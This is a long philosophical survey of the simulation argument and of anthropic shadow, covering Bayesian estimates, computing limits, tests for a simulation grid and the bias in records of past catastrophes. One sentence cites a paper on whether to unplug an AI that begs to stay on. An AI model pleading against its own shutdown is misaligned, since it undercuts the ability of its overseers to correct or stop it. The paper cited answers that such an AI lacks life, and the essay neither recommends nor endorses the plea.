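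### When the ratio is unknown

Anthony Brueckner objected that nobody can say how probable it is that simulated people greatly outnumber real ones. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument: Some Explanations*, replied that Brueckner had misconstrued the argument, which leaves all three propositions open. On the website *The Simulation Argument*, which collects the debate, Bostrom also distances himself from Weatherson's belief that simulated people outnumber real ones.

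In 2020 the astronomer David Kipping tried to allow for this uncertainty with a Bayesian calculation. He gives a prior probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that nobody ever creates simulations of this kind, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that somebody does. If there are *N* simulated realities for each real one on the latter hypothesis, the probability that we are simulated is

1/2 × N/(N + 1)

As *N* grows, this probability approaches but never reaches one half, which is just the prior probability given to simulations. Someone who began at 10 per cent would end up slightly below 10 per cent, and someone who began at 90, slightly below 90. Dividing the possibilities equally between two hypotheses gives a prior of one half, whereas dividing them equally among Bostrom's three propositions gives one third. The calculation also assumes that a hypothesis gains no probability from implying that there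 are more people like us, which followers of SIA would reject.

Thomas's argument for the simulation hypothesis relies only on the ratio of simulated to real people that we should expect if we are real, so it doesn't have to assume that the ratio is actually high. If we are real, our evidence about computers is sound, so Birch's objection no longer applies. In an example from the version published in 2024, if we are real, there is a 10 per cent chance of 100 simulated people for each real one and a 90 per cent chance of none. The expected ratio is then 10, so the odds that we are simulated are at least 10 to 1.

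Joe Carlsmith, who defended SIA at length, thinks that Thomas applies the lesson of the simulation argument at one step and forgets it at the next. If there are 100 simulated people for each real one, you must think it 100 times more likely that you are one of them than that you are real. You can satisfy this in at least two ways, depending on what you take the figures of 10 and 90 per cent to describe:

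| | 10% is the chance of simulations *if you are real* | 10% is the overall chance that simulations exist |
|---|---|---|
| You are real and simulations exist | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| You are simulated | 90.9% | 9.9% |
| You are real and there are no simulations | 8.2% | 90% |

Thomas's theorem holds either way, because on the second reading, supposing that you are real makes simulations far less likely. SIA gives the figures in the middle column, and SSA gives those in the right column if its reference class contains only people like us. The disagreement is therefore much the same as the one about Sleeping Beauty.

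Carlsmith rejects Thomas's conclusion mainly because a tiny chance of many simulations is enough to produce it. If there were one chance in a billion that our descendants would run a billion billion simulations, the expected number would still be a billion, and by Thomas's reasoning we should be practically certain that we are simulated. Carlsmith admits that dismissing such a future merely because we are real is also presumptuous, but he thinks it is less so, which is an awkward position for a defender of SIA.

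### Finding simulations, and freak observers

Bostrom and Kipping think that if we ran such simulations ourselves, we should become almost certain that we are simulated. Thomas disagrees, drawing on a point by Peter Lewis. Suppose that people in the real world run 100 simulated worlds, and people in each of those run 100 more. Only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds contain simulations, so discovering simulations in our world would reduce the odds that we are simulated from 10,100:1 to 100:1.

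That calculation assumes that simulations exist. Under Kipping's prior, there is an even chance that there are none. The discovery would rule this out, and so raise the probability that we are simulated from about 50 per cent to 99. A follower of SIA who began with the same prior would already put the odds at about 5,000 to 1 in favour of being simulated, and the discovery would lower them to 100 to 1. Brueckner doubted that simulated people could run simulations. If he is right, the discovery would show that we are real. Bostrom thinks he is mistaken, because programmers already run "virtual machines", computers simulated inside other computers, and simulated people could do the same.

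Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, objects that the same reasoning supports a rival conclusion. On some theories of cosmology, freak observers (brains that form by chance and have experiences like ours) outnumber both real and simulated people. By the same reasoning, we should then conclude that we are freak observers, which Crawford takes to show that the reasoning is flawed. In his notes on *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom replies that the theories may be wrong instead, and that most cosmologists now rule out such theories because of this problem.

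The reply is reasonable, but one could likewise conclude that few people like us are simulated. One difference is that our orderly experience is evidence against our being freak observers, but not against our being simulated. Crawford's objection is harder for Thomas to answer than for Bostrom, because even a small chance that one of these theories is true would make the expected number of freak observers per real person enormous. Thomas agrees that one can make a similar argument for being a freak observer.

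The externalist objection still applies too. Thomas allows any reference class, provided that we know nothing else about ourselves that makes much difference to whether we are simulated. If we are real, we would ordinarily say we know that our universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Simulators would probably create only a small inhabited region and make it look as if it had such surroundings. A class that contains only people in universes that really are vast therefore has few simulated members, which lowers the expected ratio. But if we use a wider class, we ignore something that a real person knows.

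Thomas tentatively suggests some ways out. Perhaps evidence consists only of how things appear, and a simulated universe can appear vast. Or perhaps real people don't know that their universe is vast, because most people to whom the universe appears vast are simulated. Thomas also considers whether they do know it but, being fallible, could still reasonably doubt it. A real person would then have evidence that she is real and still be right not to be confident of it.

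### What to expect before looking

Carlsmith thinks the usual argument starts in the wrong place. In that argument, we first draw a map of the world, with one real civilisation and many simulations of it, and then ask where we are on it. But someone who starts the map with what he can see, including the books on his shelf, already knows where he is on it. His descendants won't know which books he had, so he can add to the map that none of their simulations contains that shelf.

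This is close to Weatherson's point about unique experiences, but Carlsmith doesn't think it shows that we are real. Suppose a scientist plans to press a button that will create nine simulated copies of her present experience, identical except for the random specks of light in her visual field. It would be silly for her to pick out a speck and conclude that she is the original. If a student then told her that the scanner could now copy the specks too, her credence that she is simulated shouldn't jump from zero to 90 per cent.

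He asks instead what she should have expected before she had seen anything. Suppose you know that a world contains one real twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and that a certain bookshelf will turn up in just one of them. Nothing about the books suggests they are real, so each of the ten places is equally likely. Finding yourself in front of the shelf later gives you no reason to change your mind. If your credence that you are real in such a world is 5 per cent, your credence that you are simulated in one must be 45 per cent. You can lower both as far as you like by doubting that the simulations exist.

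This gives Bostrom a reason for the premise that Weatherson rejected. Before looking, Rat should have thought her evening equally likely to occur in any of the ten places, so it doesn't bear on whether she is simulated. This also answers Birch, because Rat is now comparing whole worlds instead of keeping her beliefs about computers and discarding those about her hands. An externalist can still insist that a real person sees something that no simulated person does.

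Weatherson's worry about how to divide up the possibilities also applies here, because one has to decide which worlds are alike enough to count as equally likely. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is under six inches is 1/2 if every length is equally likely, but 1/8 if every volume is. Carlsmith has no general rule for such choices.

His method also implies that we could be simulated even if humans never simulated anyone like us, which many people would not expect. Suppose a world government allows its citizens to simulate only squid-like people with tentacles, and everyone obeys. Our lack of tentacles would seem to show that we are real. But before looking, we might have thought it just as likely that some other species would simulate humans who expected to simulate squids. Even if humans simulating squids were ten times more likely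 than another species simulating such humans, with 1,000 simulated planets for each real one we would still be 100 times more likely to be simulated than real.

If worlds can also differ in how many people they contain, the number of people can outweigh almost any evidence. Carlsmith imagines a civilisation that is about to be destroyed by an asteroid, whose scientists find simulations hopelessly expensive and whose citizens all abhor them. If another world would contain a trillion simulated copies of this civilisation, its citizens should think they are probably simulated unless that other world was at least a trillion times less likely to begin with. They would be reasoning like the presumptuous philosopher, and hardly anything they discovered about brains or computers could change their minds. Carlsmith suggests that we can avoid this by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of people.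 The argument then rules out being confident both that most people like us are simulated and that we are not, but it doesn't determine which belief to give up.

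## Could such simulations be built, be conscious and be wanted?

Someone can accept Bostrom's indifference principle and still doubt that most people are simulated. That would require computers that can host conscious people, and some civilisations with the resources and the desire to simulate people in vast numbers.

### Conscious computers

Bostrom assumed substrate-independence, the view that a computer running the right processes could be conscious. A common objection is that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept that imitating a person's behaviour may not be enough for consciousness. A large enough lookup table could give the right output for every input without working like a brain. They therefore require the computer's own physical states to affect one another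 as the brain's do, including when someone interferes with them. If consciousness depends only on this causal organisation, any machine that has it is conscious, whether or not people call it a simulation.

Many philosophers and scientists deny that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols isn't sufficient for understanding. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system, and some of its defenders argue that an ordinary computer could reproduce everything another system does without sharing its experience. Simulators could perhaps avoid this problem by building a different kind of hardware. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to say which relevant structure it lacks, though they don't claim to refute such theories.

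In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) consider whether one may unplug an AI that begs to stay on, and answer that it lacks life. They call substrate-independence a debatable metaphysical hypothesis. They think experience is fundamental and that only living bodies that maintain themselves can be subjects of it. They argue that this view avoids having to explain how lifeless matter produces experience, but they list explaining how separate living subjects form as its main challenge.

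If digital minds cannot be conscious, you can be certain that you are not one, because you are conscious. Ancestor simulations with conscious inhabitants would be impossible, so Bostrom's second proposition, that almost no posthuman civilisations run them, would be trivially true. The trilemma would still hold, but we could not learn from it whether civilisations like ours survive or what they want, since posthumans could still run any number of unconscious simulations of their history.

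This objection applies more widely than one based on the resources a simulation needs. If consciousness metaphysically requires life, it does so in the simulators' universe too, whatever its physics. However, the objection doesn't rule out every kind of simulated life. Barry Dainton's paper *Innocence Lost*, which *The Simulation Argument* summarises, argues that we may well be living simulated lives even if computers can't be conscious. Someone could, for example, keep human bodies in tanks and feed their brains an artificial world. But each such life would need its own body, so simulated people would be much less likely to vastly outnumber real ones.

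How much these doubts matter depends on how you reason from the ratio of simulated to real people. Suppose you think there is only a 1 per cent chance that computers can be conscious, and would otherwise give equal credence to Bostrom's three propositions. Your credence that you are simulated is then about 0.3 per cent. Thomas instead reasons from the expected ratio. Suppose you think that, if you are real, there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 conscious simulated people for each real one. The expected ratio is then 10, so the odds that you are simulated are at least 10 to 1.

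### How much has to be simulated?

Consciousness might depend on details finer than synapses, such as chemistry or exact timing, and simulating a brain would then take more computing. Bostrom's figures allow for this, because a planet-sized computer that can run a trillion ancestor simulations could instead run one in which each brain takes a trillion times as much computing.

The surroundings would cost far more if the simulators had to compute them completely. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from two physical limits, on how much information fits into a region of space and on how little energy it takes to process one bit. For three possible simulations, these give:

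| What is simulated | Smallest detail | Information | Energy needed to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | About 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 10⁷⁵ bits | Roughly that of a whole star cluster converted into energy |
| Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ bits | What the sun gives off in two minutes |

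The resolution in the last row comes from IceCube, a detector at the South Pole that records high-energy neutrinos, particles that can pass through the planet. Vazza argues that any coarser simulation would conflict with these observations. An advanced civilisation could supply the energy to start such a simulation, but running it would mean updating every bit about every 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, the time a neutrino takes to cross one cell. That would take around 4 × 10⁸² operations for each simulated second, more than 10⁴⁵ times Bostrom's upper figure for simulating all human mental history. Vazza calculates that even a black hole, used as the fastest computer physics allows, would need geological ages to simulate one second.

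Bostrom replies that a simulation only has to look real to the people inside it. Computer games already draw only what a player can see. Nobody sees the centre of the Earth, so simulators could leave it out and write the neutrino detections straight into IceCube's data files. In a footnote, Vazza jokes that simulators would need only modest extra resources to keep astrophysicists busy with fake data, and they could presumably do the same for neutrino physicists.

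Vazza grants that his limits don't rule out a simulation of one person's brain in which everything else is a hallucination. He thinks a world shared by many people is different because their experiences have to agree, and once they do experiments, that agreement requires a model of the Earth down to very small scales. Edge and Brown (2026) criticised his paper in a commentary in the same journal, and their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* says he merely asserts that experiments would require such a detailed model. Vazza (2026) stood by his result in a post on Mastodon.

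Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that experiments by simulated people would require some extra computing power. People sometimes build devices that rely on microscopic processes to produce results they can check. If a simulated computer factors a large number, for instance, its user can multiply the factors together to see whether they are right. To get them right, the simulators only have to do the same calculation, without simulating every atom in the chip. The extra computing power therefore grows with the amount of computing that simulated people do and has little to do with the number of atoms in their planet. It could still become enormous if simulated people began running simulations of their own. Bostrom suggests that the simulators would then restrict them or end their civilisation, so most simulated civilisations would never simulate anyone.

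Vazza's limits also apply only to simulators whose physics resembles ours. He varied six physical constants at random over 20 orders of magnitude and found combinations that would make the low-resolution simulation of Earth feasible. People in a simulation might be no more able to work out their simulators' physics than conscious characters in *Pac-Man* would be to discover gravity.

This reply does little to help Bostrom, because his argument relies on what our descendants could do if we are real, and they would be subject to the same physics as us. If ancestor simulations took as much energy as Vazza calculates, our descendants could not run them, and the second proposition would be true. Bostrom's answer to Vazza therefore depends on the shortcuts.

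### Could any computer run our physics?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer, however powerful, could simulate our universe. They treat a complete theory of physics as a finite set of axioms from which everything follows by calculation. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues hold that some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that nature must contain something "non-algorithmic" that makes these statements true, and that a simulation would leave it out because a simulation only follows an algorithm.

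Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers that Gödel's theorems limit what one can prove about a system, not what the system can do. Redden compares this to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will eventually die out, but any laptop can run the game.

Faizal and colleagues argue that physics is beyond computers, citing several questions in physics that no algorithm can answer in general, including whether a quantum system has a gap above its lowest energy level. But a question can be undecidable across all possible systems even though a computer could follow the behaviour of each actual one. To prove their claim, they would need a natural process that does something no algorithm can do. Even that would only rule out a perfect copy of our physics on computers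 limited to algorithms. Simulators could still use shortcuts, and another universe might allow other kinds of computer.

Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, asks which universes could simulate which, without assuming that any of them has our laws. Wolpert proves that a universe that can contain a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can simulate any universe whose behaviour a Turing machine can calculate. If a Turing machine can also calculate the first universe's own behaviour, that universe can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. We might therefore live in a simulation that we run ourselves. There would then be identical versions of us at different levels, and Wolpert considers it meaningless to ask which of them is really us.

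These results concern what is logically possible. Wolpert sets no limit on time or memory and doesn't assume that our universe meets either condition, so the results are compatible with Vazza's figures. They also don't help estimate how common simulations are. Wolpert proves that one can't treat all the universes in this framework as equally likely, because there are infinitely many and giving each the same probability would make the total either zero or infinite. Bostrom's indifference principle avoids this problem because it divides credence among the people in one world. Carlsmith's method compares whole worlds, so it needs some other way of weighting them.

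### Looking for the grid

In 2014 the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed an experimental test. Suppose the simulators calculate physics on a cubic grid, as physicists do in some of their own simulations. The grid's spacing would then limit how much energy a particle can carry, and the most energetic cosmic rays would not arrive equally from all directions, because a cubic grid isn't the same in every direction. The cosmic rays already observed limit the spacing to at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ cm.

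Bostrom sees little reason to expect superintelligent simulators to use such a crude method. Beane and colleagues themselves note that physicists have better techniques, which remove these irregularities. A uniform grid covering the whole observable universe would also waste a vast amount of computing power. Some journalists reported a 2017 result by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin as proof that we are not simulated. Ringel and Kovrizhin had tried to show that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. Bostrom similarly replies that simulators could use quantum computers or fake the measurements.

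Failing to find a grid is therefore only very weak evidence that we are not simulated. If one in a hundred simulations would show a detectable grid, its absence favours our being real by only 100 to 99. Finding one would be more informative, though space could also be grainy in a real universe.

### Reasons not to run them

The philosopher Preston Greene argued in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020) that we shouldn't run such tests. Simulators may want to learn how real civilisations develop. If we discovered we were simulated, our history would diverge from any real one, and they might shut us down. Bostrom agrees that we should probably avoid a test that could settle the matter. Philosophical arguments are safer, because people in real civilisations go through the same reasoning.

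Greene also warned against running ancestor simulations ourselves. If we are simulated, the computer in the real world would have to run our simulations too, along with any run by the people inside them. Its owners might shut us down to save resources.

Harris uses this danger to argue that posthuman civilisations almost never run ancestor simulations. Any civilisation that might itself be simulated has a selfish reason to abstain. Its own simulation might not use too much computing power, but the people in it could create others, and eventually the total could be too much. Having plenty of computing power is no reassurance, since a simulated civilisation can only measure the resources inside its simulation. Even real civilisations would abstain if they couldn't be sure that they were real. On this argument, people's inability to rule out the simulation hypothesis is evidence against it.

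One objection is that humanity is already reckless about nuclear weapons and climate change. Harris answers that those are largely collective action problems, in which each country gains by carrying on whatever the others do, whereas each civilisation has its own reason not to run simulations. But people within a civilisation face the same kind of problem, because anyone who runs a simulation for fun or research gets all the benefit while everyone shares the risk.

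On his website, Bostrom points out that a tiny fraction of exceptions would be enough to make most people simulated. Suppose half of all civilisations become posthuman, and one in a million of those ignores the danger and runs a billion simulations. In the original formula, *pqN* is then 500, so 99.8 per cent of people are simulated. By Bostrom's estimates, a planet-sized computer could run those billion simulations in about four hours. Harris's argument therefore requires almost perfect restraint from posthuman civilisations, which self-interest alone seems unlikely to produce.

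The argument also becomes weaker if civilisations accept it. A civilisation convinced that almost nobody runs ancestor simulations should conclude that it is probably real, in which case running them is safe. If it then decides to run them, it has reason to think that others do too, and that it may be simulated. Greene had already noted that this makes the decision unstable.

Posthumans might abstain for other reasons. Bostrom, quoted by Mental Floss, suggests they may have better ways to study the past, or may entertain themselves by stimulating their pleasure centres directly. They might also have moral objections. In *Why Make a Matrix?*, Bostrom (2005) asks how anyone could justify creating a world whose inhabitants are deceived about their situation and suffer as people do here. But he also told the interviewer that something can happen even if it is immoral.

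### What people conclude

In the same remarks, Bostrom calls his figure of 20 per cent a "gut feeling". Harris reports that David Chalmers gives a figure of roughly 25 per cent in the book *Reality+* (2022), which defends the view that simulated people can be conscious. The book's main thesis is that virtual reality is genuine reality, so on Chalmers's view, people who learned they were simulated need not conclude that their world was an illusion. According to Georgia Tech (2026), the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson puts the odds at about 50-50. Eric Schwitzgebel considers the hypothesis highly improbable but worth taking into account in practice.

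Modest doubt about each step is enough to produce a figure of 20 or 25 per cent. There might be a 70 per cent chance of each of four conditions: that enough civilisations survive, that computers can be conscious, that civilisations have the resources to run simulations, and that enough of them want to. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 24 per cent.

Besides evidence about how often civilisations destroy themselves, several discoveries would change these estimates. A convincing theory of consciousness that excluded computers would make the second proposition true and the third false, without changing the risk of extinction estimated from ordinary evidence. A lasting, well-enforced ban on ancestor simulations would also favour the second proposition, especially if we had reason to expect other civilisations to adopt one. The third proposition is the only one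 that a single observation could almost settle. Bostrom's example is a window that pops up in front of you, saying that you live in a computer simulation and inviting you to click for more information.

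## Anthropic shadow: catastrophes missing from our past

Geologists can estimate how often natural disasters threaten a civilisation by dating old eruptions and impact craters and working out an average rate. But we could not find a record of an eruption that killed all our ancestors, because we would not be here to look. The anthropic shadow is the absence from our past of catastrophes that would have prevented us from existing, and some researchers argue that it makes such events look rarer than they are. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, describes an asymmetry between past and future, in which we can expect a large catastrophe in the near future but can't expect to find traces of one in our recent past.

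### Counting planets with survivors

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, start with a single possible disaster, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. It happens with probability P during some period, and if it happens, humans survive it with probability Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that survivors find the disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of the disaster is P = 0.5 and the probability that observers survive it is Q = 0.1. Out of 100 planets like ours, the disaster strikes 50, and observers survive on five of those. That leaves 55 planets with observers, five of which, or 9 per cent, have the disaster in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times what people would estimate from the record.

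In general the ratio is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They infer that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. The ratio is also larger for rarer events. With Q still at 0.1, it is 9.9 for a disaster with a probability of 1 per cent.

The timing of a disaster matters as well as its severity, because life can take tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. The Chicxulub impact, 65 million years ago, left enough time for humans to evolve, but a similar one two million years ago might not have. The shadow therefore hides recent disasters more than old ones, whereas erosion mostly hides old ones. Ćirković and colleagues plot known craters by size and age, and find almost none that are both large and recent. They suggest this may illustrate the shadow, but large impacts may be so rare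 that we shouldn't expect a recent one anyway.

### Which hazards, and where else to look

According to the paper, the bias affects hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are still quite uncertain, and whose frequency people estimate mainly from evidence on Earth. Its examples are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and extreme solar flares. Supervolcanoes may be the best example. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago conceivably reduced the human population to about a thousand.

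Evidence from places where a disaster would not have killed us can reduce the bias. The Moon has been through much the same bombardment as the Earth, and its craters erode far more slowly. But scientists can't yet date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago, which limits how much they help. Other galaxies give independent evidence about how often stars explode. For asteroids, telescopes now matter more than craters because astronomers can look for the objects themselves. We also know enough about nearby stars to be confident that a black hole won't hit the Earth tomorrow, and that confidence doesn't depend on the Earth having survived so far.

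The paper's most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Some people feared that particle accelerators might trigger it. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with far more energy for about 4.5 billion years without causing a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues object that Q is zero here, so observers would find an intact Earth and Moon however often vacuum decay occurs. They accept Hut and Rees's other point, that accelerators produce far fewer risky collisions than nature does, but this is reassuring only if the natural rate of vacuum decay is low. To show that it is, they rely on Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which derives a limit meant to be free of the selection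 effect.

### From the record back to the risk

The 9 per cent figure describes what survivors will probably find in the record if P is one half. But someone estimating P already knows what the record contains and has to reason from it to P. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed for this inference.

Suppose the chance of an eruption is the same in every million years, each eruption leaves survivors with probability 0.1, and people who have been around for eleven million years find exactly one eruption in the record. The record suggests a chance of 1/11 per million years, while the supposed correction would raise this to 1/2. The evidence bears on these two values as follows:

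| | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives for eleven million years | 0.14% | 39% | 281 in favour of 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 in favour of 1/2 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 in favour of 1/11 |

If eruptions had the higher chance, life would almost certainly have ended long ago. Someone who takes survival for granted ignores this, uses only the second row, and concludes that eruptions are more common than they look. Taking both survival and the single eruption into account favours the lower chance by 72 to 1. Treating the eruption as one head in eleven tosses of a biased coin, without considering observation selection effects, gives exactly the same factor. Once you know how many eruptions there were, the probability of surviving all of them depends only on how deadly eruptions are, so survival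 is no further evidence of how often they happen.

The same cancellation occurs in a more general model in the 2010 paper, although Ćirković and colleagues don't mention it. In this model there are N occasions on which a disaster could happen. Each time it happens with probability α, and it is lethal with probability β. The probability that k disasters happen and observers survive them all is

[N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

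Only the last factor contains β, and it doesn't contain α. If every value of α and β is equally likely beforehand, survivors who find two disasters in four occasions should expect α to be about 1/2, just as they would for a coin that landed heads twice in four tosses. Their survival should change only their estimate of β, from 1/2 to about 1/4.

The paper proposes a simulation but leaves the results to a later study. The simulation would create many worlds for each pair of α and β values, let disasters strike them, and examine the survivors. Ćirković and colleagues expected the values of α and β among the survivors to be strongly biased. They would be, but the bias would support Thomas, because most survivors would live in the safer worlds.

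Thomas also returns to Bostrom's fishing net, whose holes are too large to hold short fish. If you know that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no short fish. Likewise, if eruptions are always fatal, the fact that people have lasted this long is evidence that eruptions are rare, even though they could not have found a fatal eruption in their past.

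### Taking survival for granted

A defender of the shadow therefore has to explain why our survival isn't evidence, and the usual explanation is that we could not have observed anything else. Thomas replies by imagining Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no danger. Jill can see that the Earth has never had a fatal eruption, which is clearly evidence for her that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth's history. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how this could be evidence about volcanoes for either of them.

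*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point using Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival is no evidence of which gun you have, you should be willing to switch guns for the second round in return for a trivial reward. But a player who always switches survives both rounds in only about one game in 1,000, while a player who keeps the same gun survives both in about half of games.

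In the comments, Jonas Moss at first defended the view that the player learns nothing, since people can only see outcomes in which they are alive. He changed his mind after the switching argument, agreeing that it looks incoherent to treat survival as certain when estimating the risk but not when deciding what to do. He was still uncomfortable with pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence.

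### Many planets

The case for an anthropic shadow is stronger if there are many planets like ours. Suppose that the disaster leaves no observers and that its probability, P, is the same on every planet. Whatever the value of P, some planets will escape, and everyone who later lives on them will see a past without the disaster. If an SSA reasoner's reference class contains only these people, all its members see what she sees, so survival has a Bayes factor of 1 and gives her no evidence about P. Under SIA, each value of P gains weight in proportion to the number of survivors, and therefore to 1 − P. Jill would use the same factor after watching one particular planet survive. Brewer and colleagues note that SIA is consistent with the ordinary statistical practice of favouring hypotheses that make the data likely.

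SSA does not always have this result. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a 2023 post, works through a simplified Cold War. The chance that it ends in extinction is either 99 per cent or 10 per cent, and both are equally likely beforehand. A billion people live before the war and, if there is no extinction, another billion live after it. For someone born after the war, the odds in favour of the lower risk are:

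| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| Many planets with the same risk, everyone in the reference class | 48 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| Many planets with the same risk, only people born after the war in the class | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

The post covers the first row. With a single planet, SSA and SIA agree because every history still possible contains two billion people. In the second row, the lower risk means 90 times as many people born after the war, but also almost twice as many people in total. SSA compares the fractions of people born afterwards, 47 per cent if the risk is 10 per cent and 1 in 101 if it is 99 per cent, so the odds are only 48 to 1 for the lower risk. *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes this kind of result as the ordinary estimate with the doomsday argument added. The last row is the only one in which survival is no evidence about the risk.

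Only the bias in the record follows from every anthropic principle, though some defenders claim this for the whole shadow. If P is one half, 5 in 55 of the planets with observers have the disaster in their past, and counting them requires neither SSA nor SIA. But moving from this bias to a higher estimate of P requires many planets and a reference class limited to observers at our stage of history, and it is unclear what "our stage" means on a planet with a different history. Bostrom wanted anthropic conclusions to hold for every reasonable reference class, and this step fails that standard. In a large universe, followers of SSA can escape the doomsday argument by counting only observers at our stage, but that reference class makes the shadow strongest.

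### Planning before the danger

King (2023), in *Anthropically blind*, argues that anyone who reasons with the shadow would decide in advance to stop reasoning that way. In his example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land "zero", and a "one" kills the player. After seven zeros, a player who thinks her survival is no evidence about the coin puts the chance of dying on the next toss at 25 per cent. Bayes' rule gives odds of 128 to 1 that the coin always lands zero, so her chance of dying is 1 in 258.

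To compare these answers, King gives the player's friend cookies for the accuracy of each forecast, whether or not the player lives. Judged before the game starts, a plan to answer 25 per cent after seven zeros loses about 30 of the roughly 500 points the player could expect from that round. The best plan is the Bayesian one. King argues more generally that dying makes no difference to the choice of plan. Suppose you went on existing after death but could only do nothing. Every plan would have the same consequences as before, but you could now observe every situation.

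King has no complete answer for people who did not exist before the danger, such as those born after the Cold War. Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, they should choose as if someone had planned for them, and the answer depends on what the planner values. If all planets carry the same risk, a planner who cares about the survivors' total score will want them to use odds of 90 to 1, while one who cares about their average score will want even odds, as in the last row of the table.

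The difference is greatest in a thought experiment where the Large Hadron Collider breaks down whenever physicists try to switch it on, and we have to decide whether to suspect that it destroys the world when it works. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of failing for ordinary reasons, and ten in a row fail. The probability of this is one in ten billion whether or not the machine is deadly, so for an outsider the failures are no evidence of danger. But if it is deadly, anyone still alive was bound to see ten failures. Someone who takes survival for granted would conclude that the failures favour danger by ten billion to one. King thinks that so many failures would instead be evidence of something that keeps preventing the machine from working, which he calls an "anthropic angel". In that case we should expect the next attempt to fail too, and have less reason to worry.

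### Nuclear near misses

Several incidents during the Cold War came close to starting a nuclear war. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a 2022 essay, argues that our survival since 1945 makes the danger look smaller than it was, because there may be many other worlds in which such incidents led to war. *Nuclear war anthropics* discusses someone who would have put the chance of war at perhaps 25 per cent for many of the incidents, but noticed that this implied a high combined risk. If there were ten such incidents, all independent, the chance of avoiding war every time would be 5.6 per cent, so either we were lucky or the estimates were too high.

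A selection effect could explain this luck only if a war would have left almost no one to observe it. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* uses the shadow to argue that our luck is unlikely to last, but also cites estimates that an all-out war would kill around 70 per cent of people. On those figures, and leaving aside later births, 94.4 per cent of histories contain a war that 30 per cent of people survive, and 5.6 per cent contain no war. About 17 per cent of the people alive afterwards would then live in a history without a war. Selection roughly triples the chance of finding ourselves in such a history, but we should still expect to be among the survivors of a war. Michael Vassar similarly objects in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* that if nuclear wars were common and people usually rebuilt afterwards, we should expect to find evidence of one in our past.

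A reader of *We live in the luckiest timeline* thought nuclear war would have killed at most a quarter of humanity, and compared drawing anthropic conclusions from such an event to reading tea leaves. The reader added that people who see the near misses as a sign of extraordinary luck should also count the two world wars, which we did not avoid.

Near misses can still be evidence of danger for ordinary reasons. In a discussion of King's essay, one reader imagined two coins that kill you only if both land "one" on the same toss. Each coin is either fair or always lands "zero". If you have seen each coin land "one", you know both are fair, so the chance of dying on the next toss is 1/4, however long you have survived. The reader took this to be a case of anthropic shadow, but King replied that the reasoning would be the same if two ones gave you a diamond instead of killing you. A nuclear war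 may similarly require several safeguards to fail at once, and past incidents show how often each one fails.

### Overdue disasters and AI

Turchin and two anonymous co-authors defend the anthropic shadow argument but don't think it makes natural disasters an urgent problem. Even if the shadow has hidden a great deal of danger, they expect the Earth to stay habitable for at least millions of years. They worry more about "anthropic fragility", in which pressure has been building towards a long-overdue disaster that a small human action could set off. Their main example is the climate. Some models suggest that a planet like the Earth could tip into a hot, humid state with an average temperature of about 57 degrees. They argue that past warm periods can't show how close this is, because nobody would be here if the Earth had tipped.

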